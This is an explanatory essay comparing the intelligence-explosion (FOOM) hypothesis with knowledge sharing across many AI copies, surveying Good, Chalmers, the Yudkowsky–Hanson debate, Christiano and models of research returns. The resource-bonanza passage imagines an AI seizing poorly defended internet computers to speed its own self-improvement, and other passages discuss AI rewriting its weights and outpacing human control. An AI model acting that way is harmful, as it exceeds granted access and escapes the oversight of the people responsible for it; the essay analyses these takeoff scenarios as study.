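# The intelligence explosion (FOOM) and knowledge sharing across AI copies: one mechanism or two?

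## What the two ideas claim

An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in artificial intelligence (AI) capability in which each gain helps produce the next. The statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965. His version and most later ones start with AI that designs better AI, which then does the same. A newer idea is that AI could reach a similar result by sharing knowledge. Many copies of one AI could each learn a different job and then pool what they have learned, so that a single system can do all the jobs at once, even if nobody improves how it learns. It isn't obvious whether these are two processes or one process described in two ways.

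### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. The argument that follows from the definition is short:

1. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses people at all intellectual work.
2. Designing machines is intellectual work.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can.
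4. Those machines can design better ones still, and human intelligence falls far behind.

Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, and declined to guess what principles they would use.

The step from the third line to the fourth needs a further argument, because a machine that designs better than people do might still be unable to design anything better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argues in *The Singularity* that people built the first such machine, so it is within the range of what people can design. A machine that can design things beyond that range can therefore design something better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor, which is a better designer than the machine that built it.

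Chalmers also restates the argument using three levels of intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The premises are that AI will come, that AI+ will follow AI, and that AI++ will follow AI+. Each holds only "absent defeaters", by which Chalmers means disasters, a lack of inclination to build such systems, or active prevention. The last premise describes the explosion, in which AI++ comes "soon after" AI+, meaning within decades.

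Researchers disagree about what "intelligence" means. Chalmers assumes, for the sake of argument, a single measure that ranks all systems. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that researchers have no agreed measure, and cites the AI researcher François Chollet, who defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new capabilities, not how many it already has. The definition matters a good deal for the second idea, because a system that has learned a thousand trades has many more skills than before, but on Chollet's view it is no more intelligent unless it also learns more efficiently.

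The size of the steps also matters, because machines can keep improving forever without passing a fixed limit. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale, its successor adds 10 points, the next adds 5, the next 2.5, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as the argument requires, but none ever reaches 120.

### The loop and the explosion

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is AI improving the design, training or code of AI, so that the improved system carries out the next round. "Self" is meant loosely, since Ord counts both systems that rewrite their own files and systems that build a separate successor. Ord also counts cases where humans still do almost all the work, and cases where the gains quickly taper off.

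By this broad definition, RSI has already begun on a small scale. Ord's examples include AI finding better algorithms for training neural networks, designing a more efficient way to multiply matrices, and helping write the code for new AI systems. The loop can also include better chips or a better "harness", the software that surrounds a model and lets it use tools.

None of those examples is an explosion. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, 2025) distinguishes the feedback loop from the rapid progress it may produce. Progress speeds up when AI first takes over the work of improving AI, but it may slow down again if each round of improvement yields too little to drive the next. So a report that AI wrote most of the code for its successor is good evidence of a loop but fairly weak evidence of an explosion.

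FOOM is a nickname for the version of the intelligence explosion hypothesis that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, defends. In this version, the explosion is fast, taking weeks or hours rather than the years or decades others expect. It is also local, happening entirely within one AI or one project and leaving everything else far behind.

Usage of "FOOM" varies a little, and the *AI Takeoff* entry on the forum LessWrong applies it to anything from minutes to months. In his December 2008 post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky argues roughly that a process able to improve other processes will either flatline or run away once it works on itself. A reader can accept Good's argument and still reject FOOM. An explosion that took twenty years and involved every large AI company would satisfy Chalmers's premises but would be neither fast nor local in Yudkowsky's sense.

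### Weights, copies and forgetting

The second idea depends on how current AI works. A language model is a neural network, and numbers called weights determine how it behaves. During training, a program runs the network on a very large number of examples and gradually adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. The developer then deploys the finished model, making it available to users.

A model's weights are data, so anyone who has them can duplicate them. A copy is one running instance of the model. A developer with enough computers can run many copies at once without more training, and they all start from the same weights.

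*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026) notes that developers normally train a language model and then freeze its weights. This is why a model can seem to learn during a conversation and then forget. Its input includes the conversation so far, so earlier corrections influence what it writes next, but its weights do not change. The next conversation starts with the same weights and without the earlier text.

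Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), describes writing essays with a model passage by passage. Its suggestions for the first few paragraphs would be bad, but they became good after he rewrote one and explained what was wrong. By the end of the session, the model had lost that grasp of his style. A user can save notes and load them next time, but notes leave out details. Patel found that when one coding tool compressed a long session into a summary, it would undo an improvement that had been hard to find, because the summary left out the reason for it.

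Continual learning is learning that goes on during use and lasts beyond the session, as a human employee's does. Leaving the training program running is not enough, because a network that trains on new material tends to lose what it learned from the old, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), calls the problem "totally curable" in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview hosted by the investment firm Sequoia Capital. Sutton has co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, which is a reason to take his optimism seriously but also to discount it slightly.

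Keeping weights frozen is a convention that researchers have begun to break. Faisal (2026), in *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights*, describes a November 2026 experiment in which Jiajun Fan's team gave a model with 27 billion weights access to those weights and to its own graded answers on mathematics problems. The model found an internal pattern that distinguished the answers it finished from those that exceeded the length limit, and weakened that pattern by editing its weights directly. Its accuracy rose by 6.6 percentage points on 490 unseen problems.

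### A thousand copies

A developer might run a thousand copies of one model, each doing a different job, such as handling a hospital's billing, drafting leases or scheduling lorries. On Monday, the billing copy learns which insurers reject which codes, and the leasing copy learns which clause the other side's lawyers always strike out. Overnight, the developer combines what all the copies learned. Every copy starts Tuesday with that combined knowledge, so the billing copy could also draft the lease.

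Fleet-wide knowledge sharing, or shared learning for short, combines what separate AI copies have learned so that every copy can use it. Human firms do this to a limited extent through manuals, meetings and apprenticeships, but people can't copy a colleague's skills directly. Patel thinks this difference is large enough to produce what he calls a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion".

After 250 working days, the thousand copies have done 250,000 days of work, which would take a single employee a thousand years. That figure somewhat overstates the fleet's gain, because it amounts to one year in each of a thousand trades. The fleet clearly gains breadth, but whether it also gains depth depends on how much a lesson from one job helps with another. A knack for spotting errors in invoices probably carries over to customs forms, but probably helps little with lorry schedules.

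The example combines learning on the job with sharing between copies, but either can exist without the other. A copy could learn its own job for years and share nothing. A developer could also keep the weights frozen during the day, collect records from every copy, and use them to train the next version, so that the copies share knowledge without learning on the job. Real systems may pass through something in between. According to a comment beneath Patel's essay, the developer in the scenario *AI 2027* adds a round of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) every week and eventually every day, with a growing share of the data coming from real jobs, and the nightly merge is the extreme form of this arrangement.

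### One process, two, or a process and its input

Patel described both ideas in a November 2025 interview with Ilya Sutskever, the head of the company Safe Superintelligence, on the Dwarkesh Podcast. In the first, an AI that learns very efficiently becomes at least as good as Sutskever at machine-learning research and improves its own algorithm. In the second, the AI never improves its own algorithm, but its copies learn every job in the economy and merge what they know, and the result still functions as a superintelligence. As Patel phrases it, the second would work even if the first failed, which may be right but assumes that the two are separate.

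A more useful way to separate the two ideas is to distinguish what a system has learned from its learning procedure, meaning the architecture and algorithms that turn experience into knowledge and skill. Monday's work in the example adds to what the system has learned and appears to leave its learning procedure unchanged. Looking at who changes the weights is less useful. The model in Fan's experiment edited itself, which puts it on Ord's list of possible RSI loops, but a copy that learns to bill insurers may also end up with altered weights.

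The question has three possible answers. The two ideas describe one mechanism if pooling what the copies learn is itself a round of recursive self-improvement (RSI), so that what they learn today makes them learn faster or better tomorrow. They describe two mechanisms if a fleet of copies could become superhuman with a fixed learning procedure, without earlier gains speeding up later ones. Shared learning is an input to RSI if it affects later progress mainly through AI research, by supplying training data or by making the copies that do the research more expert. The cases could also overlap. For example, some of the copies might work on AI research, and some of what they learn would then go directly into the design of the next model.

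A related claim is that shared learning can produce superhuman AI but is a weaker route than an intelligence explosion. "Weaker" can mean that it is slower, reaches a lower maximum capability, or depends more on the outside world, and evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others.

Speed means capability gained per month, not the length of a cycle. Ord calls the time needed for one pass through an improvement loop the generation time. Forethought estimates it at about three months for software, because training a new leading model takes roughly that long, though fine-tuning takes much less. A nightly merge has a far shorter cycle, but it could still improve capability more slowly if each merge adds little.

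The ceiling is the level at which gains stop. Forethought estimates that software could become about a trillion times (twelve orders of magnitude) more efficient before it reached physical limits, though it describes this estimate as very uncertain. If the learning procedure is fixed, the copies instead stop improving when they have learned everything that procedure can extract from the work available to them.

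A software loop can run largely on a developer's own computers, but shared learning needs employers to hand over real jobs, and it needs the results of that work, which can be slow to appear. A badly drafted lease, for example, may take years to cause a dispute. Sutskever's answer to Patel partly addressed this. He thought very rapid economic growth was possible, but said that the world is really big, its parts move at different speeds, and countries with friendlier rules would grow faster.

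These three properties don't have to occur together, as RSI itself shows. Forethought describes a loop in which AI and robots build chip factories, whose chips then run better AI. This loop is the slowest and depends most on the physical world, since each round takes years and needs mines, power and construction sites. Yet Forethought estimates that adding it and better chip design to the software loop raises the total room for growth from about twelve orders of magnitude to about twenty-three, using only energy captured on Earth.

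## Yudkowsky's argument for FOOM

Good's argument leaves open how fast an intelligence explosion would be. Yudkowsky tried to answer that in December 2008, in a series of blog posts he wrote while debating the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky, in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, argues that an AI able to redesign itself would break with the trends of human history, and a post he published the next day adds other reasons to expect sudden jumps. Together they amount to roughly this argument:

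1. Natural selection kept improving brains, up to the human level, with no sign of slowing down.
2. Human brains have hardly changed in ten thousand years, yet people have used them to build up knowledge and wealth at an accelerating rate.
3. Neither evolution nor people could use the results to redesign whatever was doing the improving.
4. An AI that understood AI well enough could do exactly that.
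5. A process that feeds on its own output in this way will either stall early or grow extremely fast.
6. An AI with roughly human skill at AI research would be past the point where it stalls.

Yudkowsky concludes that the first AI to reach that level goes FOOM. Most of the criticism targets the claim that such a process must either stall or run away, but the claims about evolution and about AI rewriting itself are also weaker than they appear.

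### Five levels

Any finished piece of work, such as a bridge, depends on a long chain of earlier improvements. Yudkowsky sorts these improvements into five levels, though he admits that the boundaries are somewhat arbitrary.

| Level | What it covers | For a human bridge-builder |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive | The process that designs the mind | Natural selection |
| Cognitive | The algorithms that do the thinking | The brain's circuitry |
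| Metaknowledge | Discoveries about how to make discoveries | Science and mathematics |
| Knowledge | Facts and theories about the world | How gravity works |
| Object | The problem at hand | The bridge |

In humans, changes at the bottom of the table have almost no effect at the top. An engineer may learn a lot from building bridges, but the engineer's neurons still work by the same rules. An AI that writes a chess program is in much the same position. It uses its own knowledge and algorithms, and its programmers occupy the level that natural selection occupies for people.

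Now suppose the AI's next programming task is to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. If the AI's own memory runs on the old algorithm, it can install the new one in itself. It then has a better memory for every later problem, including deciding what to improve next. The algorithm it wrote as object-level work is now part of its metacognitive level, and the AI has taken over the job of designing itself from its programmers.

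Hal Finney, a professional programmer, asked in the comments what "better" would mean here. A new algorithm might store memories well but retrieve them slowly. The AI might also study its old algorithm and find nothing to improve, as Finney expected he would if he studied most standard algorithms. Yudkowsky replied that a sophisticated AI would know what its memory was for and how much computing time it justified, so it could judge whether a new algorithm was better. An AI without that insight would depend mostly on its programmers. This reply addresses what "better" would mean, but it doesn't show that large improvements exist.

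In the example, the AI is also a program with separate parts that it can read and replace. Most of the ability of today's language models lies in their weights, which nobody wrote by hand. A reader of the follow-up post foresaw something like this in 2008. He suspected that a working AI's code would be short and already well optimized, and that the mind itself would be a mass of learned coefficients too tangled for the AI to reorganize.

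That makes each cycle of the loop longer but doesn't break it, because an AI can still build a better successor, as the same reader accepted. Swapping a memory routine might take minutes, whereas training a new leading model takes months. Fan's self-editing model suggests that there is sometimes a faster way.

### Flatline or FOOM

Yudkowsky uses a bond to show the effect of closing the loop. In his example, a $100 bond pays $10 a year. An owner who spends the interest has received $10 after one year and $300 after thirty. The total follows the equation y = mt, where t is time and m is a constant. An owner who buys more bonds with the interest also earns interest on the interest, so the total grows faster as it gets larger. The equation becomes dy/dt = my, whose solution is exponential. At 10 per cent a year, the original $100 grows to about $1,745 in thirty years.

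Yudkowsky argues that people have not yet used the gains from intelligence to improve the brain itself. Evolution worked on brains at a roughly constant rate and produced steady or slightly accelerating gains. Human brains then stayed roughly the same while producing exponential growth in knowledge and wealth. If an AI's discoveries also improve the AI, Yudkowsky thinks its progress is very unlikely to settle at a pace that suits human observers. The curve "should either flatline or blow up". It would avoid both outcomes only if returns diminished at exactly the right rate, a narrow possibility he calls the "soft-takeoff keyhole".

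Yudkowsky says that equations like the one for the bond can't really describe a self-improving AI. He uses them only to explain why the future may not continue past trends.

Yudkowsky's own examples of flatlining are real programs, such as optimizing compilers. A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions a computer can run, and an optimizing compiler also makes those instructions faster. When programmers run one on its own code, it becomes faster but still applies the same optimizations, so a second pass normally gains nothing. Yudkowsky also considers a more favorable case, where the faster compiler has time to find a few more optimizations. If the first pass makes it 20 per cent faster, the second brings the total to 24 per cent and the third to 24.8, and the total gain never exceeds 25 per cent.

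EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s, came closer to recursive self-improvement. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, some of which could rewrite others and themselves. For instance, it began with a rule to investigate extreme cases and moved on to investigating cases close to the extremes. EURISKO helped design computer chips, and it won a championship in the war game *Traveller* without having played a human beforehand. In 2008 Yudkowsky thought it might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built. Yet its changes to itself led to fewer and fewer further changes, even with Lenat pruning the heuristics, and eventually it stopped improving.

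Yudkowsky's explanation is that both programs were far weaker than the people who wrote them. Each had a small stock of possible improvements and couldn't think of new ones once those ran out. Lenat decided instead that such programs lacked common knowledge, and he spent the following decades on Cyc, a huge collection of everyday facts entered by hand. Yudkowsky thinks Cyc was a waste of Lenat's career, because facts are useless without the algorithms to think with them. The disagreement also bears on shared learning, which adds knowledge but doesn't, at least directly, improve algorithms.

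Both programs also stalled. Nobody has yet seen a FOOM, so the case for one has to rest on what evolution and human progress show about returns.

### Diminishing returns, brakes and the keyhole

Phil Goetz, a regular commenter on the posts, doubted that those returns were as good as Yudkowsky supposed. Knowledge feeds on itself, he argued, only while it keeps spreading into new fields. Researchers who stay in one field, such as curing cancer or making faster chips, get logarithmic returns, so they need exponentially more resources just to keep up a constant rate of progress. An AI that keeps working on the single problem of improving itself should expect the same. (His exception for new fields happens to favour shared learning, in which the copies spread out over as many jobs as possible.)

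Goetz also thought that Yudkowsky had left out negative feedback, meaning anything that resists growth more strongly as growth speeds up. Yudkowsky asked for an example other than diminishing returns, which he thought the historical record had nearly ruled out. He offered one himself, the bureaucracy that builds up in good times and slows economic growth. But he blamed that on human stupidity and conflicting incentives, and asked why an AI wouldn't remove whatever was holding it back. Goetz answered that both societies and AIs grow until they are as complex as they can manage, so their problems grow with them. He said Yudkowsky should work out the equations with specific numbers if he wanted to call FOOM almost inevitable.

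Returns are hard to judge partly because they look different depending on the measure. Michael Vassar, another commenter, observed that the number of features on a chip has grown faster than spending on making chips, which looks like increasing returns. The same progress shows steeply diminishing returns when measured by how many moves ahead a chess program can look. Yudkowsky added a postscript to the original post withdrawing some of his confidence about knowledge. He wrote that wealth had clearly grown exponentially, but he wasn't sure it made sense to say that humanity had learned as much since 1938 as in all of history before then.

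A later commenter rejected the keyhole altogether, arguing that a gentle takeoff only requires a small value of m, the constant in the bond equation. The constant can take any value, and no particular value divides slow growth from fast. If m is 0.07 a year, the total doubles about every ten years. At 0.7 it doubles every year, and at 7 every five weeks.

This is true of the bond, but Yudkowsky is thinking of a messier process, in which the growth rate itself changes as the AI improves. In that process, a slight difference in returns can determine whether growth stalls or runs away. Even growth that eventually runs away can look ordinary for thirty years before it shoots upwards, so we can infer little about when a runaway would happen from the fact that it would.

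Goetz also asked how Yudkowsky could know that a takeoff would take an hour or a day and not six months, when he had said its path was too irregular to calculate. Yudkowsky replied that astronomers can estimate the size of the keyhole that the asteroid Apophis would have to pass through to hit Earth, even if they can't predict exactly where it will go. In his view, a takeoff on a human timescale is a similarly small target, just as temperatures that people can live in are rare in the universe.

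The comparison is weaker because an AI's speed isn't a random draw. Human researchers build the early versions, and Goetz noted that even a very intelligent AI would depend for a while on people to make its parts. The process therefore starts at a human pace, and how long it stays near that pace is an open question.

Chip-making is a partial test, because faster chips help engineers design the next ones. In another 2008 post, Yudkowsky guessed that this loop was weak. He thought that if Intel's engineers had to use ten-year-old computers, each doubling might take nineteen months instead of eighteen. A former Intel employee replied that design work speeds up almost in proportion to computing power, because it relies heavily on simulation. He estimated that computers from ten years in the future would make design cycles hundreds of times faster, although new manufacturing processes would still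 need slow physical experiments. Yudkowsky thanked him and said he'd had no idea. If the estimate is roughly right, a fairly strong loop ran for decades and produced steady exponential growth. The loop wasn't fully closed, because the engineers' minds stayed the same, but it shows that slow steps elsewhere in a process can hold feedback to a moderate pace.

### Other reasons to expect a jump

Yudkowsky calls self-improvement the most important reason to expect a hard takeoff, but he also gives others. These matter partly because they could push an AI whose self-improvement would otherwise stall into runaway improvement.

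A resource bonanza is one way an AI's self-improvement could speed up. Yudkowsky imagines an AI on a thousand processors that is improving itself so slowly that its current plans will take fifty years. It then gains many more computers, either by renting them or by taking over badly defended ones on the internet. Even if 10,000 times as much computing power makes it improve only ten times faster, its plans will take five years instead of fifty. Each later improvement to its code also runs on 10,000 times as much hardware, which makes further improvements more likely. Yudkowsky compares this to adding uranium to a pile, where the atoms behave as before but each neutron is more likely to hit one.

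The scenario assumes that the AI starts small. *Foom & Doom 1*, a later essay on the debate, describes the classic version as a "brain in a box in a basement", which a small team takes from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or perhaps months, with very little computing power. Today's leading models need enormous data centres. A developer that already uses a substantial share of the world's AI chips cannot multiply its supply by 10,000 overnight, so this kind of jump now looks less likely than it did in 2008.

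Hardware overhang is a similar idea, except that the unused capacity is already inside the machine. Neurons fire about 100 times a second, whereas an ordinary processor in 2008 ran at two billion cycles a second. Yudkowsky thought that computers already had far more speed than anyone knew how to use for thinking, and that the right algorithm would put that speed to use all at once. One commenter objected that the brain makes up for its slowness by doing an enormous number of things in parallel. Yudkowsky suspected that most of this parallel activity was a workaround for slow neurons, but that was a guess about neuroscience.

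Yudkowsky uses "insight" to mean knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier, as calculus did for physics. The chess computer Deep Blue searched vast numbers of positions, while its opponent Garry Kasparov relied on his grasp of the game's patterns. Yudkowsky expects "the real FOOM to occur" only when an AI understands AI theory as human researchers do, well enough to rewrite the field's standard textbook. Goetz pointed out that this would be quite a visible milestone, and that people might have years or decades of warning before an AI reached it.

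The last reason comes from biology. Human brains are about three times as large as those of a typical primate of our size, and the prefrontal cortex is about six times as large, but humans can do vastly more than chimpanzees. General intelligence may therefore have a threshold, where a few final changes turn a fairly clever animal into one that can build rockets. Yudkowsky said this evidence only "lightly suggests" a threshold, because humans and chimpanzees separated long enough ago for many small changes to add up.

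Culture could also explain the gap. Humans pass on what they learn, so each generation starts with more knowledge than the last, and a small difference in individual ability could have grown into a huge one. Yudkowsky later listed as an open problem how much of the gap comes from smarter individuals and how much from a one-time gain in the ability to accumulate knowledge. If most of the gap comes from that one-time gain, the comparison gives less support to a loop of better and better minds, and more to the idea that pooled learning is powerful by itself.

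### If weaker self-improvers come first

In Yudkowsky's argument, rapid progress begins when a capable self-improver arrives. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who has debated the speed of takeoff with Yudkowsky, argues that before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at improving AI, someone will build one that is mediocre at it, and before that one that is bad at it but still worth using. Each will speed up research a little. By the time the excellent one arrives, researchers will already be moving quickly and will have made the easier discoveries. Progress could still become extremely fast, but people would see it speeding up first, without a sudden break.

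Yudkowsky agrees that weaker systems come first but doesn't think they make much difference. He expects a self-improving AI to stall without outside help until it is good enough for each gain to lead to a larger one. Some AIs would fall in between and make slow, steady progress, but he thinks this middle range may be narrow and that any AI in it is on its way to FOOM. A gradual change in the underlying process can still have abrupt results. In a nuclear pile, the reaction dies out at 0.9994 new neutrons per neutron but grows without limit at 1.0006.

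Yudkowsky and Christiano mainly disagree about whether a mediocre self-improver would be useful enough to change the field before a better one appears. The order of events so far fits Christiano's view, since small improvement loops already exist and haven't led to an explosion. Yudkowsky can fairly reply that people still do much of the work in these loops, so none of them yet tests an AI that improves itself unaided.

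### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) recast the dispute as a question about investment. An AI can use its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, which then let it think more or better. Yudkowsky calls these gains the returns on cognitive reinvestment. Good's argument does not address whether those returns can keep the process going. Chalmers had already asked a version of this question, which was whether a given increase in a designer's intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of what it can design.

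Yudkowsky borrows the letter k from nuclear physics, where it stands for the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. He describes three possible worlds:

- In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below one. Search spaces are so vast that returns grow only as the logarithm of the work. If an AI invests 1,000 units of work and gets back 3, reinvesting those 3 units raises the next return only to about 3.001.
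- In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above one. AI speeds up the whole world economy, which might double every month to a year, but no single AI dominates. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson.
- In an "intelligence explosion", k is well above one and each round is short.

The length of a round, called the generation time, matters as much as k. In the first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. The number grew that slowly because a small share of the neutrons came out late. If all had come out at once, with the same k, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

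The same reasoning explains why Yudkowsky expects an AI to start with its own code. An investment that returns 0.1 per cent every hour, with the returns reinvested, grows more than 6,000-fold in a year, so it beats one that returns a hundredfold over the same year. New chip factories take years to build, so an AI trying to improve quickly would leave them until it had no more software to improve or computers to rent. The length of this phase is less clear. In 2008 Yudkowsky spoke of weeks or hours, but the 2013 report allows for anything from seconds to years.

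Yudkowsky thinks the strongest evidence comes from human evolution. The change from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as the change from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, as it might have if each improvement were much harder than the one before. Natural selection is also very inefficient, has no foresight, and used essentially the same methods throughout. If a process like that could keep making better brains at a steady pace, researchers who get smarter as they go should speed up. Yudkowsky calls this summary "incredibly oversimplified", though he thinks a fuller analysis reaches about the same conclusion.

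The argument's weak point is its assumption that selection pressure for intelligence was steady. Yudkowsky had acknowledged in 2008 that this pressure may have grown stronger in recent human evolution, perhaps because people preferred clever mates. If it did, a steady pace of improvement is what diminishing returns would look like. The fossil record also stops at the human level. Yudkowsky answers that nothing suggests the problem becomes suddenly harder just beyond that level, and that the many errors psychologists find in human reasoning show plenty of room for improvement. This is a decent argument that intelligence can improve beyond the human level, but it doesn't establish how difficult that improvement would be.

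Chess gives evidence on both sides. Exponential growth in computing power lets a fixed program look only a few moves further ahead and raises its rating roughly linearly, which supports the logarithmic view for hardware. Better algorithms have helped more. A modern program on a ten-year-old computer would play better than a ten-year-old program on a modern one, even though Intel spends far more on chips than enthusiasts spend on chess programs. But people wrote the better programs, so their success doesn't show that an AI could keep producing better designs.

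Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, is harder to interpret because, as Yudkowsky noted during the 2008 debate, the same figures fit several explanations. Chips might improve with time, with research effort, or with investment that grows faster than the chips improve, which would mean diminishing returns. Only the research-effort explanation clearly implies that faster researchers would get faster chips. Yudkowsky doesn't put much weight on Moore's law anyway, because he expects better algorithms to matter more than speed.

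Yudkowsky's sample scenario treats predicting how proteins fold as a mark of great capability, which an AI would reach after a long run of self-improvement and then use to build microscopic machines. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, largely solved that problem in 2020 without improving itself. This doesn't refute the scenario, which also requires an AI that can design new proteins for its own purposes. But it shows that a specialized system can reach what looked like a late milestone without an intelligence explosion.

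### What the warning depends on now

Yudkowsky still takes the intelligence explosion seriously, but his case that AI is dangerous no longer depends on it. In 2025, he and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the book's online supplement, *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* answers "Probably". Yudkowsky and Soares call very fast self-improvement "decently likely", but write that their argument doesn't require it. The argument requires only that AIs keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass people, whether quickly or slowly. The possibility of a fast takeoff matters because such a takeoff would leave less time to act.

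*More Was Possible*, Clara Collier's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in Asterisk, treats the intelligence explosion as a central premise that Yudkowsky and Soares barely defend. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to the review, points out that the AIs in the book's main story can't improve themselves much and don't become vastly superintelligent until people have lost control. According to the reply, Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the story this way to show that their argument doesn't require extensive self-improvement or vast superintelligence.

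Collier then accepted that her wording about FOOM had been too extreme, but she still held that the book's scenario makes sense only if there is "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AI of general human ability and the systems before it. This narrower point is a good one, because an argument can drop FOOM as a premise and still assume a sudden jump, since an AI could leap ahead of earlier systems for reasons other than self-improvement.

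Yudkowsky and Soares do think such jumps are likely, and they still use chimpanzees as evidence. They argue that human brains are three or four times larger than chimpanzee brains but otherwise very similar, so perhaps an AI needs only one more three- or fourfold increase in size. But according to the supplement, models grew about a thousandfold in four years, from 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, chiefly weights) in GPT-2 to an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion in GPT-4. The models improved a great deal over those more than six triplings, but no single tripling opened a gap like the one between chimpanzees and people, which suggests that size alone isn't the threshold.

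Self-improvement is now one of many candidates for the missing piece. The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement says there could be a dozen, and suggests that AIs may be held back by poor long-term memory and the lack of continual learning. If so, something might "click" once developers fix these problems. Both ideas would then depend on the same advance, since Patel's fleet of copies can't learn on the job without it.

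## The mathematics of runaway feedback

Yudkowsky and his critics disagree about how strongly an AI's present capability speeds up further gains. Researchers who model this usually start with a single equation:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is capability, dA/dt is how fast it grows, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The growth exponent, p, determines how much a rise in capability speeds up progress. If p is 0, capability has no effect on progress, so A rises by the same amount every year. If p is 1, doubling A doubles the yearly gain, as with the reinvested bond in Yudkowsky's example.

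The growth pattern of A changes at p = 1. If p is between 0 and 1, A gains more each year, but its percentage growth falls. At 1, percentage growth stays the same, and A grows exponentially. Above 1, percentage growth rises with A, and the curve becomes vertical at a definite date. Mathematicians call this a singularity, which here means only that A passes every finite level before that date.

Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year:

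| Growth exponent | Time to reach 100 | Time to reach 10,000 | Time to reach 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 18 years | 198 years | 1,998 years |
| p = 1 | 4.6 years | 9.2 years | 13.8 years |
| p = 1.5 | 1.8 years | 1.98 years | 1.998 years |

Each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the last. With p at 1.5, each takes about 71 per cent as long as the one before. Times that shrink by a constant proportion add up to a finite total, so the curve becomes vertical at two years. With p at 0.5, each doubling takes 41 per cent longer than the last.

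The equation partly supports Yudkowsky's claim that self-improvement should either flatline or blow up, because steady exponential growth requires p to be exactly 1. But when p is only slightly above 1, growth can take a long time to blow up. With the same starting values, the curve becomes vertical after 1/(p − 1) years, which is 20 years if p is 1.05 and 100 years if p is 1.01. At p = 1.01, A would reach about 38,000 after ten years, compared with 22,000 under exponential growth, and an observer with rough measurements might not notice the difference. Values below 1 don't produce a flatline either. At p = 0.5, the percentage growth rate keeps falling, but A eventually passes any level.

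### Where the exponent comes from

To find p, researchers need a model of how research works. Many recent ones build on the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of technological progress:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is a constant for how productive it is. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make only twice as much progress, because they repeat each other's work or get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta) allows for ideas getting harder to find. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, which improved language models but was a gain researchers could make only once.

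If the amount of labour is fixed, p is 1 − β, which is below 1. In this model, a fixed group of human researchers can't sustain exponential progress, let alone cause an explosion. Jones attributes past exponential progress to exponential population growth.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. Let C be the computing power that runs the AI researchers, and let A be their efficiency, meaning how much research work they do per unit of computing power. Research labour is then L = C·A. For example, a software improvement that halves the computing power each copy needs lets the developer run twice as many copies on the same machines. Putting C·A in place of L gives:

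dA/dt = δ(C·A)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, δC^λ is constant, and this equation has the same form as the first, with p = 1 + λ − β. Growth is therefore explosive when λ is greater than β. A 1 per cent rise in efficiency provides 1 per cent more AI labour, which raises the growth rate by about λ per cent, but new ideas also become harder to find, which lowers it by about β per cent.

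Studies that measure AI progress usually report a different number, the returns to research, r. This is how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and in Jones's model it equals λ/β. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes this ratio to a study of research productivity that Nicholas Bloom and colleagues published in 2020. (Ord's paper uses the letter r for p, which invites confusion.)

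The ratio follows from Jones's equation. For progress to continue at a constant percentage rate, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β. If research labour doubles, L^λ rises by a factor of 2^λ, so A can double λ/β times before the greater difficulty of finding new ideas cancels out the extra labour. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses this relationship to estimate r from historical data, dividing the growth rate of AI efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. This works as long as progress is roughly steady.

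When AI does the research, r determines whether the loop can sustain itself. Doubling research effort doubles efficiency r times, and each doubling of efficiency doubles the available AI labour. If r is above 1, the developer then has more than enough labour for the next doubling of effort. Since λ/β is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, r and p cross 1 together.

Still, r and p differ, and Tadepalli's equations imply that p = 1 + β(r − 1). *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation from the research group Epoch AI, has default values of 0.4 for λ and 0.32 for β in its software equation. These give an r of 1.25 and a p of 1.08.

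A p of 1.08 means very gradual acceleration. The percentage growth rate would rise tenfold only after efficiency had increased about three trillion times. Forethought's rough estimate of the total room for software improvement is about a trillion times, so the software would reach its ceiling first. If r were the same but β were 1, p would be 1.25, and the growth rate would rise tenfold after a ten-thousandfold improvement. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, but how sharply also depends on β.

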